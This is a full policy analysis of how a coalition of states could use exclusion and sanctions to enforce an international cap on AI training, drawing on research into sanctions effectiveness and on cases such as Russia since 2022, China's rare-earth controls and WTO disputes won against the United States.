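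Russia's suspension was still in force after the FATF's October 2026 meeting, and Russia was on neither of the FATF's lists. Olga Polyakova, a deputy governor of Russia's central bank, told a parliamentary committee that Russia had been nominated for the lists 14 times, the Russian news agency Prime reported on November 24 (ПРАЙМ, *Банк России готовится к комиссии ФАТФ в 2028 году*, 2026). She dismissed the nominations as political moves by Ukraine, but said the central bank was preparing very seriously for a FATF evaluation in 2028 because the result matters for trade with friendly countries.

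There is no sign that the suspension changed Russia's conduct of the war, but Russia still has a reason to keep its financial rules in order, because it could be listed. This fits Downs and Jones's argument fairly well, since a government can protect its reputation with bankers while ignoring its reputation on matters of war. Russia also kept some access to the wider FATF network. In June 2024 it held the presidency of the Eurasian Group, a regional anti-money-laundering body (Report.az's *FATF maintains Russia's suspended membership status*, 2024).

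### From the G8 back to the G7

Russia had already lost its place in a more prestigious club, the G8, formed when it joined the Group of Seven rich democracies in the late 1990s. In March 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, the other seven leaders suspended its participation, abandoned plans for a June summit in Sochi and met in Brussels instead. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said his country was not clinging to the group. In 2017, Russia announced that it was leaving permanently.

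After the other seven members excluded it from the G8, Russia kept Crimea, and in 2022 it invaded the rest of Ukraine. It also stayed in the larger G20. Australia, which hosted the G20 summit in 2014, suggested it might keep President Putin out, but the foreign ministers of Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa objected, and Putin attended. The seven controlled the G8 but could not keep Russia's leaders out of other meetings they attended.

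The G8 mostly offered prestige and regular access to other leaders, and Russia evidently valued Crimea more. Readmission apparently has some value in a negotiation, since a draft American peace plan in November 2025 included an invitation to rejoin. But President Trump has repeatedly said that removing Russia was a mistake, and a violator has less reason to make concessions if it expects its most powerful former partner to invite it back. This one case cannot show that exclusion never works, especially because Western governments began imposing economic sanctions at about the same time.

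### What an AI violator could lose

Research and safety testing offer more practical benefits than a leaders' summit, but the nineteen would lose something by withholding most of them.

| What the nineteen could withhold | What the violator would lose | What the nineteen would lose |
|---|---|---|
| A place in a network of government AI safety institutes | Joint testing and a say in how to measure dangerous abilities | Regular contact with officials who know the violator's models |
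| Shared test results | Information about weaknesses in its own and other models | The violator's test results |
| Research exchange | Foreign students, staff and partners | The violator's researchers and ideas |
| Seats on standards bodies | Influence over rules its exporters may have to follow | A common standard, if the violator writes its own |
| Foreign capital | Cheaper money for chip factories and data centers | Profits their investors would have made |

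The threat of expulsion also works only against members. Nine countries and the EU set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024 without China, so the network cannot threaten to expel China.

Withholding test results could make everyone less safe. If the nineteen discovered a type of model that could help people make biological weapons, they would want the violator to know before it released one. They could stop sharing testing methods and research that help its developers, but they should probably keep sending urgent warnings. The violator might lose less than from a complete cutoff, but the nineteen would have no reason to break their own boycott in an emergency.

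Private buyers might avoid the violator's AI without being asked. A government that hid a training run from inspectors may also have hidden bad test results, and a hospital or bank choosing a model has good reason to care. The violator would lose only customers who worried about safety and had an alternative. The forbidden model might attract other buyers because it was more capable.

Investors raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. Banks leave grey-listed countries because the extra checks cost more than the business is worth. But a country with the world's best AI model might be an excellent investment, so news of the breach could attract capital. Governments would have to ban the investment or make it less profitable, for instance by requiring banks to set aside more money against loans to the violator's AI companies. Each government would again be tempted to let its own investors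 continue while others stopped.

Suppose the violator has a $2 trillion economy and expects the model to be worth $100 billion a year, as in the earlier tariff example. If a listing reduced its capital inflows by 2.6 percent of GDP for a year, the country would have to replace $52 billion of foreign money. If the replacement cost three percentage points more in interest, the country would pay about $1.6 billion extra a year. Even at Kida and Paetzold's 7.6 percent, the extra interest would be only about $4.6 billion. A listing would do far more damage to a country that could not find another lender, because its projects would stop. But such a country probably could not afford a frontier model.

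### A rival club in Shanghai

China has been building an organization that could take in a state excluded by others. Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on July 16, 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). They included Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony, although WAICO is outside the UN system, as China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) notes.

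Eight more countries soon joined WAICO, which was still settling its leadership and governance (SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, 2026). Iran, Vietnam, Brunei, Togo and Sudan signed on July 31 (Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). Iran was on the FATF's black list and Russia's FATF membership was suspended, but both countries joined WAICO.

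WAICO's stated aims include wider access to AI technologies and services, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). At the conference where China announced the organization, President Xi promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years. These benefits are useful to a country with few AI specialists, and a state expelled from a Western research program might accept them as a partial replacement.

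The rule against states that refuse to impose sanctions could fail if a rival organization replaced even some of the benefits those states lose. In the earlier example without a threshold, a state lost 2.5 units by imposing sanctions, but by refusing it lost benefits worth 4 units, such as a place in a research program. If a rival organization could replace half of those benefits, the state would lose only 2 units by refusing, so it would do better to refuse and change clubs.

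WAICO probably could not do as much for a violator that wanted to train frontier models. China's own chip supply is constrained, and the suppliers in Pax Silica control much of what a large new data center needs. WAICO could replace lost training programs, standards and diplomatic partners more easily than advanced hardware. It might therefore do more to keep third countries out of the coalition than to help the violator.

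WAICO might also come to enforce limits on AI. In Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), the legal scholar Jianyun Huang proposed giving it binding safety standards, monitoring and a shared pool of computing power. WAICO could then withhold computing power from a member that broke the rules. But this design is Huang's own, and Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) describes the founding agreement's aims only as making AI beneficial, safe and fair.

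The effect of exclusion would depend largely on whether China had signed the cap. If it had, it would have a reason to keep WAICO from helping the violator, and the twenty states could promise to withhold benefits from a violator in every AI organization they belong to. If the cap were a Western project that left China out, China could gain a new partner by offering the violator the benefits the others had withdrawn.

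## How often have multilateral sanctions worked?

Governments have threatened or imposed sanctions well over a thousand times since 1945, and researchers have tried to count how often the target gave way. Their estimates of the success rate range from under 5 percent to 56 percent, mostly because they define sanctions and success differently.

### From 34 percent to 5 percent

*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) is the best-known record and covers 174 cases, from the Allied blockade of Germany in the First World War to a threat against Ecuador in 2000. Some cases had several targets or went through distinct phases, so the dataset has 204 observations.

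They gave each observation two marks from 1 to 4, one for how far the sender got what it wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the marks and counted 9 or more as a success, so both marks had to be at least 3. If the target gave in completely (4) but sanctions played only a minor part (2), the score was 8 and the case counted as a failure. But a case could count as a success if the sender only partly achieved its goal and sanctions made a modest contribution (3 for each).

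| What the senders wanted | Successes | Observations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A modest change, such as freeing a political prisoner | 22 | 43 | 51% |
| A new government or a move to democracy | 25 | 80 | 31% |
| An end to a minor military adventure | 4 | 19 | 21% |
| A weaker foreign military | 9 | 29 | 31% |
| Another major change of policy | 10 | 33 | 30% |
| All goals | 70 | 204 | 34% |

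An earlier edition, covering 115 cases up to 1990, also reported a 34 percent success rate. Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, re-examined its 40 successes and accepted only five. Pape counted a case as a success only if the target conceded a significant part of the demand after the sender threatened or imposed sanctions, and if no other explanation for the concession was more credible.

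| Pape's verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Force decided the outcome | 18 | Nigeria's army overran the breakaway state of Biafra |
| The target conceded nothing important | 8 | Egypt refused international control of the Suez Canal in 1956 |
| It was an ordinary trade dispute | 6 | The United States and Chile argued over the price of copper |
| The evidence was unclear | 3 | South Africa squeezed Lesotho's economy while sending commandos across the border |
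| Sanctions succeeded | 5 | India partly closed its border with Nepal, which later agreed to consult it on defense |

Five successes out of 115 cases is a little over 4 percent, and Pape considered three of the five trivial. In those three, the Soviet Union released six British prisoners, Canada dropped a plan to move its embassy in Israel, and El Salvador kept three convicted murderers in prison. In one of the other two, South Korea gave up buying a French plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel.

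Some of these corrections are hard to dispute. The 1990 edition credited sanctions with making Greece back down in 1925, but the League of Nations had rejected sanctions and sent warships. Other corrections depend on a judgment about motives. Pape attributes the British and French retreat from Suez to a Soviet nuclear threat, while many historians give more weight to Washington's refusal to help Britain defend the pound. Pape also scrutinized the claimed successes more closely than the failures, so the success rate was much more likely to fall than to rise.

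Kimberly Ann Elliott, one of Hufbauer's co-authors, replied in the same journal, and Pape defended his original conclusion in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. The 2007 edition kept the broader standard. Hufbauer and colleagues agree that sanctions alone rarely achieve major goals, but they ask whether sanctions helped, since governments usually combine them with diplomacy and sometimes with force. They also point out that some sanctions had little chance of changing the target's policy. In their view, American sanctions on China after the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre were largely meant to show disapproval.

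Pape's question is closer to the one facing the nineteen states, which plan to act without force. But the 5 percent figure comes mainly from sanctions that governments imposed in political disputes, so it leaves out most cases where a threat alone was enough.

*Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) describes a dataset of 1,412 cases that includes such threats. In 567 of them, the sender never went beyond a threat. Nearly half of all the cases are pure trade disputes, which Pape excluded. The success rate depends on what counts as success and on whether researchers treat cases with no known outcome as failures or leave them out.

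| What counts as success | All 1,412 cases | 1,024 cases with a known outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The target gives in, partly or fully | 27.2% | 37.5% |
| The sender does better than the target, in the coders' judgment | 32.2% | 44% |
| The target gives in or the two sides negotiate a settlement | 40.8% | 56% |

The same cases can therefore support a claim that sanctions usually fail or that they usually succeed, depending on the definition of success. The strictest definition suits an AI cap best, because the one in the last row would count a compromise as a success even if it let the violator keep its forbidden model in return for more inspections.

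The third release of *The Global Sanctions Data Base* covers 1,325 cases from 1950 to 2022, including the first sanctions over Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and separates cases with one sender from those with several.

### The violations that never happen

Counts of imposed sanctions leave out the governments that were deterred by the threat of them. Suppose that 100 governments would break the AI cap if nobody punished violations. Eighty of them depend so heavily on the other members that a credible threat of sanctions stops them. The other 20 break the cap anyway. The coalition sanctions all 20 and gets four to back down. A researcher who counted only imposed sanctions would report a success rate of 20 percent, although the policy had worked on 84 of the 100 governments.

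Sanctions are subject to what social scientists call a selection effect. The governments that end up under sanctions are mostly those that expected them and decided to accept them, so they are the hardest to influence.

In data that include threats, Morgan and colleagues counted 576 successes, including negotiated settlements, and 262 of those, or 45 percent, came before the sender had imposed anything. Senders imposed sanctions in 845 cases and succeeded in 314 of them, or 37 percent. These figures still miss some successes because the researchers found their cases by searching news archives. They would have missed warnings that diplomats kept private, and governments that foresaw sanctions and never did anything to provoke a threat.

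Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, looked for that kind of government. In the late 1970s the US Congress passed laws that threatened sanctions against countries seeking nuclear weapons. Countries that relied on the United States for trade and protection then had much more to lose by starting a weapons program than isolated countries did. If the threat worked, new programs should have stopped among the dependent countries but continued among the isolated ones.

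Miller found this pattern in data on countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000. After the late 1970s, only insulated, inward-looking regimes pursued nuclear weapons. U.S. sanctions on these regimes then failed to stop programs already under way, which made the whole policy look ineffective. Miller also argues in the thesis *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* that a credible threat of sanctions can stop an existing program if the country depends on the United States and had underestimated the risk of being sanctioned.

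This is encouraging for an AI agreement because it suggests that the threat of penalties can deter governments that are never sanctioned. But the threat came from one very powerful country acting under its own laws, and a coalition may find it harder to make its threats credible. Many of the dependent countries also relied on American military protection, and the fear of losing it may have mattered as much as the fear of losing trade. A coalition that could withhold only chips and access to markets would have a weaker threat.

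Imposing sanctions may also deter other governments, even if the sanctions fail against the target. Hufbauer and colleagues cite a 2007 study of sanctions imposed during armed conflicts, which found that both the target and countries in a similar position were modestly less likely to start new conflicts over the next five years. So the nineteen might have good reason to penalize a violator even if it had already finished its model and would clearly never delete it.

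Deterrence also requires that the coalition stop punishing a government once it complies. Miller (2019) warned that sanctions lose their force if targets expect to suffer them whatever they do. If the nineteen kept a chip ban in place after the violator deleted its model, other members would learn that cooperating with inspectors gained them nothing.

### Do more senders help?

*Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions* (Drezner, 2000) lists at least four early studies that found the least cooperation among the countries imposing sanctions in the most successful cases. This is surprising because a government under sanctions from one country can usually trade with others, so sanctions ought to work better when more countries join.

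Coalitions with significant cooperation got fewer concessions than senders acting without help, even though they had more trade to withhold, so weak pressure does not explain the difference. In the 110 cases that Drezner compared, these coalitions accounted for 56 percent of the target's trade on average, compared with 18 percent for senders without help.

Drezner tested two possible explanations and found little support for either. One is that senders look for allies mainly in the hardest disputes. The other is that a coalition has to unite around a principle, such as the sovereignty of an invaded country, and then cannot compromise on it. Cooperation was no more common in territorial disputes, for example, or when the sender expected further conflict with the target.

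The remaining explanation was backsliding, in which governments join sanctions and later abandon them. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, President Carter stopped most American grain sales to it. Eight days later, Canada, Australia, Argentina and the European Community promised not to replace the American grain. Within days, the Soviets offered Argentina 25 percent above the market price, and Argentina withdrew from the embargo. Australia and Canada then increased their sales. The Soviet Union imported a record 31 million tons of grain in 1980, and President Reagan lifted the embargo three months after taking office.

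A target that expects some of the sanctioning governments to drop out will wait for them to do so. Waiting is less likely to work against a government that imposes sanctions alone, because it has no partners to lose.

The success of multilateral sanctions seems to depend on support from an international organization. Drezner identified 24 cases in which one had called for or enforced the sanctions. The table combines the estimates for cooperation and for institutional support, with other conditions held equal. A country that imposes sanctions alone scores 0, and a higher score means larger concessions. The units are arbitrary.

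| Cooperation among senders | Without an international organization | With one |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| Modest | −1.2 | +0.2 |
| Significant | −1.8 | +0.5 |

Sanctions by a big coalition succeed much less often than those by a lone sender when no organization is involved, and somewhat more often when one is. The figures for sanctions involving an organization are less certain because they add up several estimates from few cases.

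International organizations can achieve this by channeling money to members that lose the most trade, as happened with Jordan and Turkey during the sanctions on Iraq. They also bring members together regularly, so that each can see the others are still complying, and give governments a reason to refuse companies that want to resume sales. Leaving is also less attractive, because a government that backs out weakens an organization it may need for other purposes. Because organizations rarely rely on punishing deserters, they ease the second-order free-rider problem without an endless chain of punishing those who fail to punish.

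In *Coercive Cooperation* (1992), the political scientist Lisa Martin had already argued that coalitions form around a leader that is willing to accept heavy losses of its own, because those losses give others reason to believe that it won't abandon them. She also argued that participation spreads, since each country gains more from taking part when others do. The grain embargo showed that defection can spread in the same way.

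Later evidence is more favorable to multilateral sanctions. In the larger dataset, Morgan and colleagues report that the target gave in to multilateral sanctions 51 percent of the time and to unilateral ones 31 percent. Bapat and Morgan (2009), in *Multilateral versus Unilateral Sanctions Reconsidered*, had already found that multilateral sanctions succeed more often, using an earlier version of the data. They also found that the advantage depends on how many issues are in dispute and whether an international institution is involved. A coalition with a single demand can agree fairly easily on what would satisfy it, but if it has several, the target can divide the members by offering each one the concession it cares about most.

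The datasets probably disagree because they contain different disputes. The larger one includes many trade disputes and low-profile threats, while Hufbauer's team concentrated on prominent foreign policy cases. Their 2007 edition also dropped the earlier negative finding. It reports that average cooperation was the same in successes and failures overall, but higher in successes when senders sought a major change of policy. The studies come closest to agreeing on institutional backing. In *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness* (2013), Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues systematically varied the statistical assumptions and found that the involvement of an international institution and severe costs to the target consistently predicted success.

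### Trade with the target

Sanctions can also fail when the coalition holds together, because countries outside it can replace the lost trade. This practice is called sanctions busting, and researchers often call a government that helps the target a black knight. In the data of Hufbauer and colleagues, targets received such help in 11 percent of the successes and 23 percent of the failures. Cases with a black knight lasted more than 13 years on average, compared with less than six for other cases. The help probably prolongs the sanctions, but long sanctions also leave more time for a helper to appear.

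*Unmasking the Black Knights* (Early 2011) argues that profit is a stronger motive for undermining sanctions than politics. Traders do the most damage when evading sanctions is very profitable, and many of the countries they operate from are close allies of the country imposing the sanctions. An ally has less reason to fear punishment because the sanctioning country needs it for other purposes. An AI coalition should therefore watch its own members and friends as closely as its rivals, particularly trading centers where companies can resell chips with little scrutiny.

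Senders can respond with secondary sanctions, which penalize companies in other countries for dealing with the target. These extend a coalition's reach but also start new disputes with governments that never agreed to the original sanctions.

### Russia since 2022

The broadest recent test of multilateral sanctions began in February 2022, when Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Russia's economy was worth about $2 trillion, the same as the violator's in the earlier tariff example. The United States and its allies had warned of severe sanctions for months, but the threat did not prevent the invasion.

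Nearly 40 economies restricted exports to Russia, including the United States, the members of the European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Together they produced more than half the world's output. They also froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves and cut major Russian banks off from SWIFT, the main messaging network for international payments. China, India, Turkey and the Gulf states did not join, and Russia's veto ruled out UN sanctions.

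The coalition acted within days of the invasion, partly because officials had prepared the measures beforehand. Russia had also prepared by building up reserves and reducing its use of the dollar after the milder sanctions of 2014.

| Measure | Intended effect | How Russia adapted |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on chips and other military parts | Fewer missiles, drones and tanks | Bought them through China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates |
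| Limit on the price of Russian oil | Less revenue without a world shortage | Assembled a fleet of old tankers that did not need Western insurance |
| Freeze on central bank reserves | A financial crisis | Restricted outflows of money and raised interest rates |
| Loss of Western markets and suppliers | A deep recession | Moved trade to China, India and Turkey |

The ban on chip exports to Russia used the foreign direct product rule to cover many chips made abroad. Deliveries collapsed in the spring of 2022 but had largely recovered by the following year, though Russia often paid far more than before. Many of the parts that investigators found in Russian missiles were ordinary chips made for appliances and industrial machines and sold by thousands of distributors. A coalition withholding AI chips would have an easier task, because a large training run needs thousands of expensive chips from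 a handful of companies, while a missile needs a few dozen cheap ones.

The price cap on Russian oil shows how countries that impose sanctions try to limit the harm to themselves. Russia is one of the world's largest oil exporters, so stopping its sales would have raised prices everywhere. In December 2022, the Group of Seven, the EU and Australia instead let their companies ship and insure Russian crude only if it sold for $60 a barrel or less. If Russia exported 3 million barrels a day by sea when oil was worth $80, a perfectly enforced cap would cost it $60 million a day, or about $22 billion a year. If three-quarters of that oil moved on tankers outside the coalition's control, the loss would fall to about $5.5 billion a year.

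From the summer of 2023, Russia sold much of its crude above the G7 price cap. India had bought almost no Russian crude before the war in Ukraine, but soon got more than a third of its crude imports from Russia. Trade between Russia and China rose from about $147 billion in 2021 to roughly $240 billion in 2023. Some Western goods also reached Russia through nearby countries. EU exports to Kyrgyzstan, for example, increased about tenfold between 2021 and 2023.

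In April 2022 the International Monetary Fund expected Russia's economy to shrink by 8.5 percent that year. It shrank by less than 2 percent and then grew by about 4 percent in each of the next two years. Much of the growth came from military spending, which rose to around 7 percent of GDP. By early 2024, Western intelligence officials estimated that Russia was producing about 250,000 artillery shells a month, well over twice as many as the United States and Europe combined. Iran had supplied Russia with drones, and North Korea had supplied shells and sent soldiers later in 2024.

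The costs grew more slowly. Russia's central bank raised its main interest rate to 21 percent in October 2024 to control inflation, and growth fell to about 1 percent in 2025. The United States had added to the pressure in December 2023 by threatening secondary sanctions on foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's arms industry. Many Chinese and Turkish banks then began to delay or refuse such payments. Traders found smaller banks and intermediaries to handle them, but had to pay for the service.

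In August 2025 President Trump put an extra 25 percent tariff on Indian goods over India's purchases of Russian oil. That October the United States imposed sanctions on Rosneft and Lukoil, Russia's two largest oil companies. The Russian government's oil and gas revenue fell by about a quarter in 2025, though lower world prices and a stronger ruble also contributed. By September 2026 oil was near $100 a barrel, after a rally linked to the war between the United States and Iran. At that price Russia earns more from each barrel even at a large discount, so events unrelated to Ukraine can undo part of the pressure.

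The coalition held together better than the one behind the grain embargo. The EU has to renew its main sanctions by unanimous vote every six months, and Hungary repeatedly threatened to refuse, but every renewal passed through the end of 2025. In December 2025 the EU also used an emergency power to keep the Russian reserves frozen without further six-monthly votes. This fits Drezner's account of how institutions prevent backsliding. The United States was less steady and did not join when the EU and Britain lowered the oil price limit to $47.60 in September 2025.

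By the end of 2025 Russia had not withdrawn from Ukraine or stopped attacking it. That result rates a 1 or 2 on the Hufbauer scale, too low to reach the overall score of 9 needed for success, so the sanctions count as a failure up to then. Pape would treat much of the policy as economic warfare, which aims to weaken an army and can work without persuading its government. By that standard the sanctions achieved more, though nobody can observe how many weapons Russia would have built without them.

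### The odds for the twenty states

The record makes some predictions for the coalition of nineteen, although none of the past cases involved an AI model.

| Feature | Evidence | Do the nineteen have it? |
|---|---|---|
| A modest demand | 51% success, against about 30% for most larger demands | Yes for a pause and inspections, probably not for deleting a frontier model |
| A friendly target | 46% success against friendly states, 19% against hostile ones | It depends on the violator |
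| An early, credible threat | 45% of successes, including settlements, came before any sanctions | Yes, if the agreement fixes the penalties in advance |
| Backing from an institution | Coalitions do better than lone senders when they have it | Only if the agreement's own body can act |
| High costs for the target | 3.3% of GNP in successes, 1.6% in failures | Yes for a country that needs their chips and markets |
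| No outside help for the target | Help in 11% of successes and 23% of failures | Only if the main suppliers and trading centers cooperate |

The size of the demand and the target's relationship with the sanctioning countries matter most in combination. Ordering a government to give up an AI model it considers vital would count as demanding a major policy change. For demands of that kind, Hufbauer and colleagues report that sanctions succeeded in 56 percent of cases against friendly states, 29 percent against neutral ones and none against hostile ones. With only 33 observations, the exact percentages are unreliable, but sanctions succeeded more often against friendlier states for most goals. Friendly governments have more trade and goodwill to lose, and they worry less that giving in once will weaken them in a later conflict.

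When major demands succeeded, sanctions cost the target 5.5 percent of GNP on average, compared with 0.7 percent when they failed. For a violator with a $2 trillion economy, those losses would be about $110 billion and $14 billion a year. The violator in the tariff example expected its forbidden model to be worth $100 billion a year, so the nineteen would need sanctions as severe as those in the average success. Pape doubted that greater economic damage helps at all, and pointed out that Iraq had lost 48 percent of its GNP for more than five years without giving in. The later finding that severe costs predict success counts against Pape's view as a general rule, though Iraq is an exception to that finding.

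Hufbauer and colleagues also advise imposing full sanctions at once, because a target uses any delay to find new suppliers and rally its public. Successful sanctions lasted 4.4 years on average and failed ones 8.4, though part of the difference arises because sanctions normally end when they succeed. The advice still supports starting high on the penalty ladder when a government has hidden its training run. But even successful sanctions took far longer than the twelve days in which the violator could train a model ten times over the cap. Judging by this record, sanctions are unlikely to interrupt a run but have a better chance of deterring one or getting the model deleted later.

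Sanctions may work without all nineteen members. In Barrett's model, at most seven states could discipline one another, and Drezner's results suggest that a few reliable countries can achieve more with sanctions than a large group that is likely to split. A small group would not be enough for a general trade embargo, because the violator could sell its goods elsewhere, but a chip ban depends on far fewer countries. If the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the United States all kept to the ban, the other members would mainly have to stop their own companies from reselling chips.

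Those few governments would still need the support of an institution. A body like the certification organization could provide that support, because its members would be bound in advance by its rulings. The council in the MIRI draft might not, because a single veto could stop it from calling for sanctions. The states that wanted to act would then have to form an ad hoc coalition, and such coalitions got fewer concessions than single countries acting alone.

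## Can other states bind the United States or China?

A ban on AI chips needs only about five governments, but one of them is the United States. If the United States broke the cap, the coalition would lose its largest member, and the other four suppliers would have to cut off a country that helps protect them. If China broke it, the coalition would be punishing a country that already struggles to buy advanced chips and can stop selling materials the coalition needs.

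| | If the United States is the violator | If China is the violator |
|---|---|---|
| What others could withhold | Chip fabrication, memory, lithography machines and chip materials; export markets | Chips, memory and chipmaking machines it can still buy; export markets |
| What it could withhold from them | Chip designs and design software, the best AI models, its market, dollar payments, military protection | Rare earths and magnets, gallium, germanium, batteries, its market |
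| Who would have to join | Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan for chips; the EU and China for trade | The United States and the same four for chips; the EU and large developing countries for trade |

### Allied leverage over the United States

Nvidia relies on TSMC to make nearly all its chips, and most of the advanced packaging also happens in Taiwan. If South Korea withheld its high-bandwidth memory, Micron could not fill the gap. Chip factories in the United States need ASML's machines, spare parts and engineers. Japanese firms supply most of the light-sensitive coatings for advanced chips, and Tokyo Electron has almost no competition in the machines that apply them.

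Few industries are as concentrated as AI chip production. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares AI chips with the goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, tries to keep from countries seeking nuclear weapons. Each of those goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. If Taiwan alone stopped its shipments, American data centers would be getting few new AI chips within months.

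But the four suppliers also depend on the United States. North American customers provided about 70 percent of TSMC's revenue in 2024, and Taiwan relies on American weapons to deter a Chinese attack. The United States bases tens of thousands of troops in Japan and South Korea. ASML's most advanced machines use light sources that it makes in San Diego, so Washington could stop it from building those machines for anyone.

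A complete break might even leave the United States ahead. A chip ban makes a violator fall behind only if other countries keep buying chips. If the United States responded by withholding Nvidia's designs and American chip design software, those countries would also get few new AI chips, and the United States already has most of the world's AI computing power. AI would slow down everywhere, which is roughly what the cap was meant to achieve, but this would be an extremely expensive way to do it.

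Forethought, a research organization, argues that middle powers such as Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom have influence because the United States needs their help to beat China. That puts them in a good position to bargain for a share of the benefits of AI, but not to punish the United States, because cutting off its supplies would also help China. A threat to do so is more believable if China has signed the same cap and inspectors can confirm that China is still complying.

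Ordinary trade gives the coalition less leverage. In Hufbauer and colleagues' data, sanctions that achieved major demands cost the target an average of 5.5 percent of GNP. For the United States, that would be about $1.7 trillion a year, or roughly half the value of its exports. The coalition would have to block more than half of those exports to cause a loss that large, since some of the workers and factories would find other customers.

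### Leverage over China

China looks more exposed to trade pressure. It exported about $3.8 trillion of goods in 2025, and a loss of 5.5 percent of its GNP would be a little over $1 trillion, less than a third of those exports. The United States and the EU would have to stop nearly all their imports from China to impose a loss that large by themselves. Many of the other buyers are developing countries that get cheap machinery, phones and solar panels from China and have no replacement ready.

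The chip ban would now deprive China of less. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under license, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said Chinese companies had ordered few of them while they built up their own supply, though he thought Chinese chips were probably many years behind. The coalition could still withhold memory, design software, and parts and repairs for the older lithography machines in Chinese factories. An offer of better chips might also influence China more than the threat of losing the H200.

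### China's rare-earth controls

In 2025 China showed how a great power can make export controls too painful for the country imposing them. China refines more than 90 percent of the world's rare earths, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). These 17 metals are used in electronics and in the strong magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles.

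In April 2025, after President Trump sharply raised tariffs on Chinese goods, China began requiring export licenses for seven rare earths. Car factories ran short of magnets within weeks, and Ford stopped production at a Chicago plant for several days in May. Late that month, the United States restricted sales of chip design software to China. It lifted the restrictions in early July, after China agreed to issue the licenses faster.

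The next round followed the same pattern. On September 29 the US Commerce Department extended its Entity List restrictions to any firm at least half owned by listed companies. Ten days later China added five more rare earths to its controls and claimed authority over goods made abroad. A foreign company would need a Chinese license to sell certain products to another foreign company if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of the products' value. China would review uses in advanced chips case by case. The United States had controlled foreign-made chips in much the same way for years.

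Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff, then met President Xi in South Korea on October 30. China suspended the October controls for a year. The United States halved one of its tariffs and suspended the new ownership rule for a year. China had got Washington to suspend a tighter export control less than six weeks after it was imposed.

The suspension is still temporary. On November 9, 2026, China extended it by two months, to January 10, 2027 (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). A separate suspension, covering gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States, runs until January 27, 2027 (Open Magazine, *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027*, 2026). The April 2025 licensing rules have remained in force, according to Global Rift. American officials complained in September 2026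 that rare-earth deliveries were falling short (*Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington*, 2026). China can therefore increase pressure by approving licenses slowly, without announcing a new sanction that others could call a breach of the truce.

China did not get everything it wanted. The United States kept its controls on the most advanced chips, and three days before the two presidents met in November 2026, the Commerce Department made it harder for Chinese companies to rent such chips in overseas data centers. Washington seems willing to give up newer or less important controls in exchange for access to rare earths, but not the main ones.

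Smaller members of a coalition may give in to pressure more easily. On September 30, 2025, the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips in the Netherlands. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory a few days later, and European carmakers began to run short of parts. The Dutch government suspended its order on November 19. If China broke an AI cap, it could put similar pressure on the Netherlands, whose lithography machines no other member could replace. The nineteen would need to stockpile magnets and critical metals before any violation and agree to share them with whichever member China targeted.

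### Antigua, Brazil and the size of the punisher

The United States may not comply even when a small state wins a case against it at the World Trade Organization. In 2003 Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean country with fewer than 100,000 people, complained that American laws against online betting shut out its gambling companies. It largely won on appeal in 2005, but the United States did not change its laws to comply.

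Antigua then asked for permission to suspend trade benefits worth $3.4 billion a year. The United States said the right figure was $500,000. In December 2007 the arbitrators set it at $21 million. They accepted that Antigua would mostly hurt itself by taxing American goods, so they allowed it to suspend protection for American copyrights and other intellectual property instead. The WTO gave final authorization in 2013, but Antigua has never used it. Even full retaliation would have cost the United States only about 0.00015 percent of its 2007 GDP. The United States had announced in 2007 that it would withdraw its promise to open its gambling market, and it compensated several larger trading partners for the change.

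Brazil did better in a dispute over American cotton subsidies. It won its case in 2005, and in 2008 it won a ruling that the United States had still not complied. Under the arbitrators' formula, Brazil could impose about $829 million in retaliation for the first year, nearly 40 times Antigua's limit. In March 2010 Brazil published a list of 102 American products that would face higher tariffs. It also prepared to suspend some American patents and copyrights, which would have drawn drug companies and film studios into the dispute.

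The day before the tariffs were due to start, the United States agreed to pay Brazil $147.3 million a year for a fund to help Brazilian cotton farmers, and to change its export credit guarantees. In 2014, after Congress had rewritten the subsidies, it paid another $300 million to end the dispute. The threat of retaliation clearly influenced the United States, but for four years the main result was payments to Brazil, while American farmers kept their subsidies. A government that had trained a forbidden model might also offer money and keep the model.

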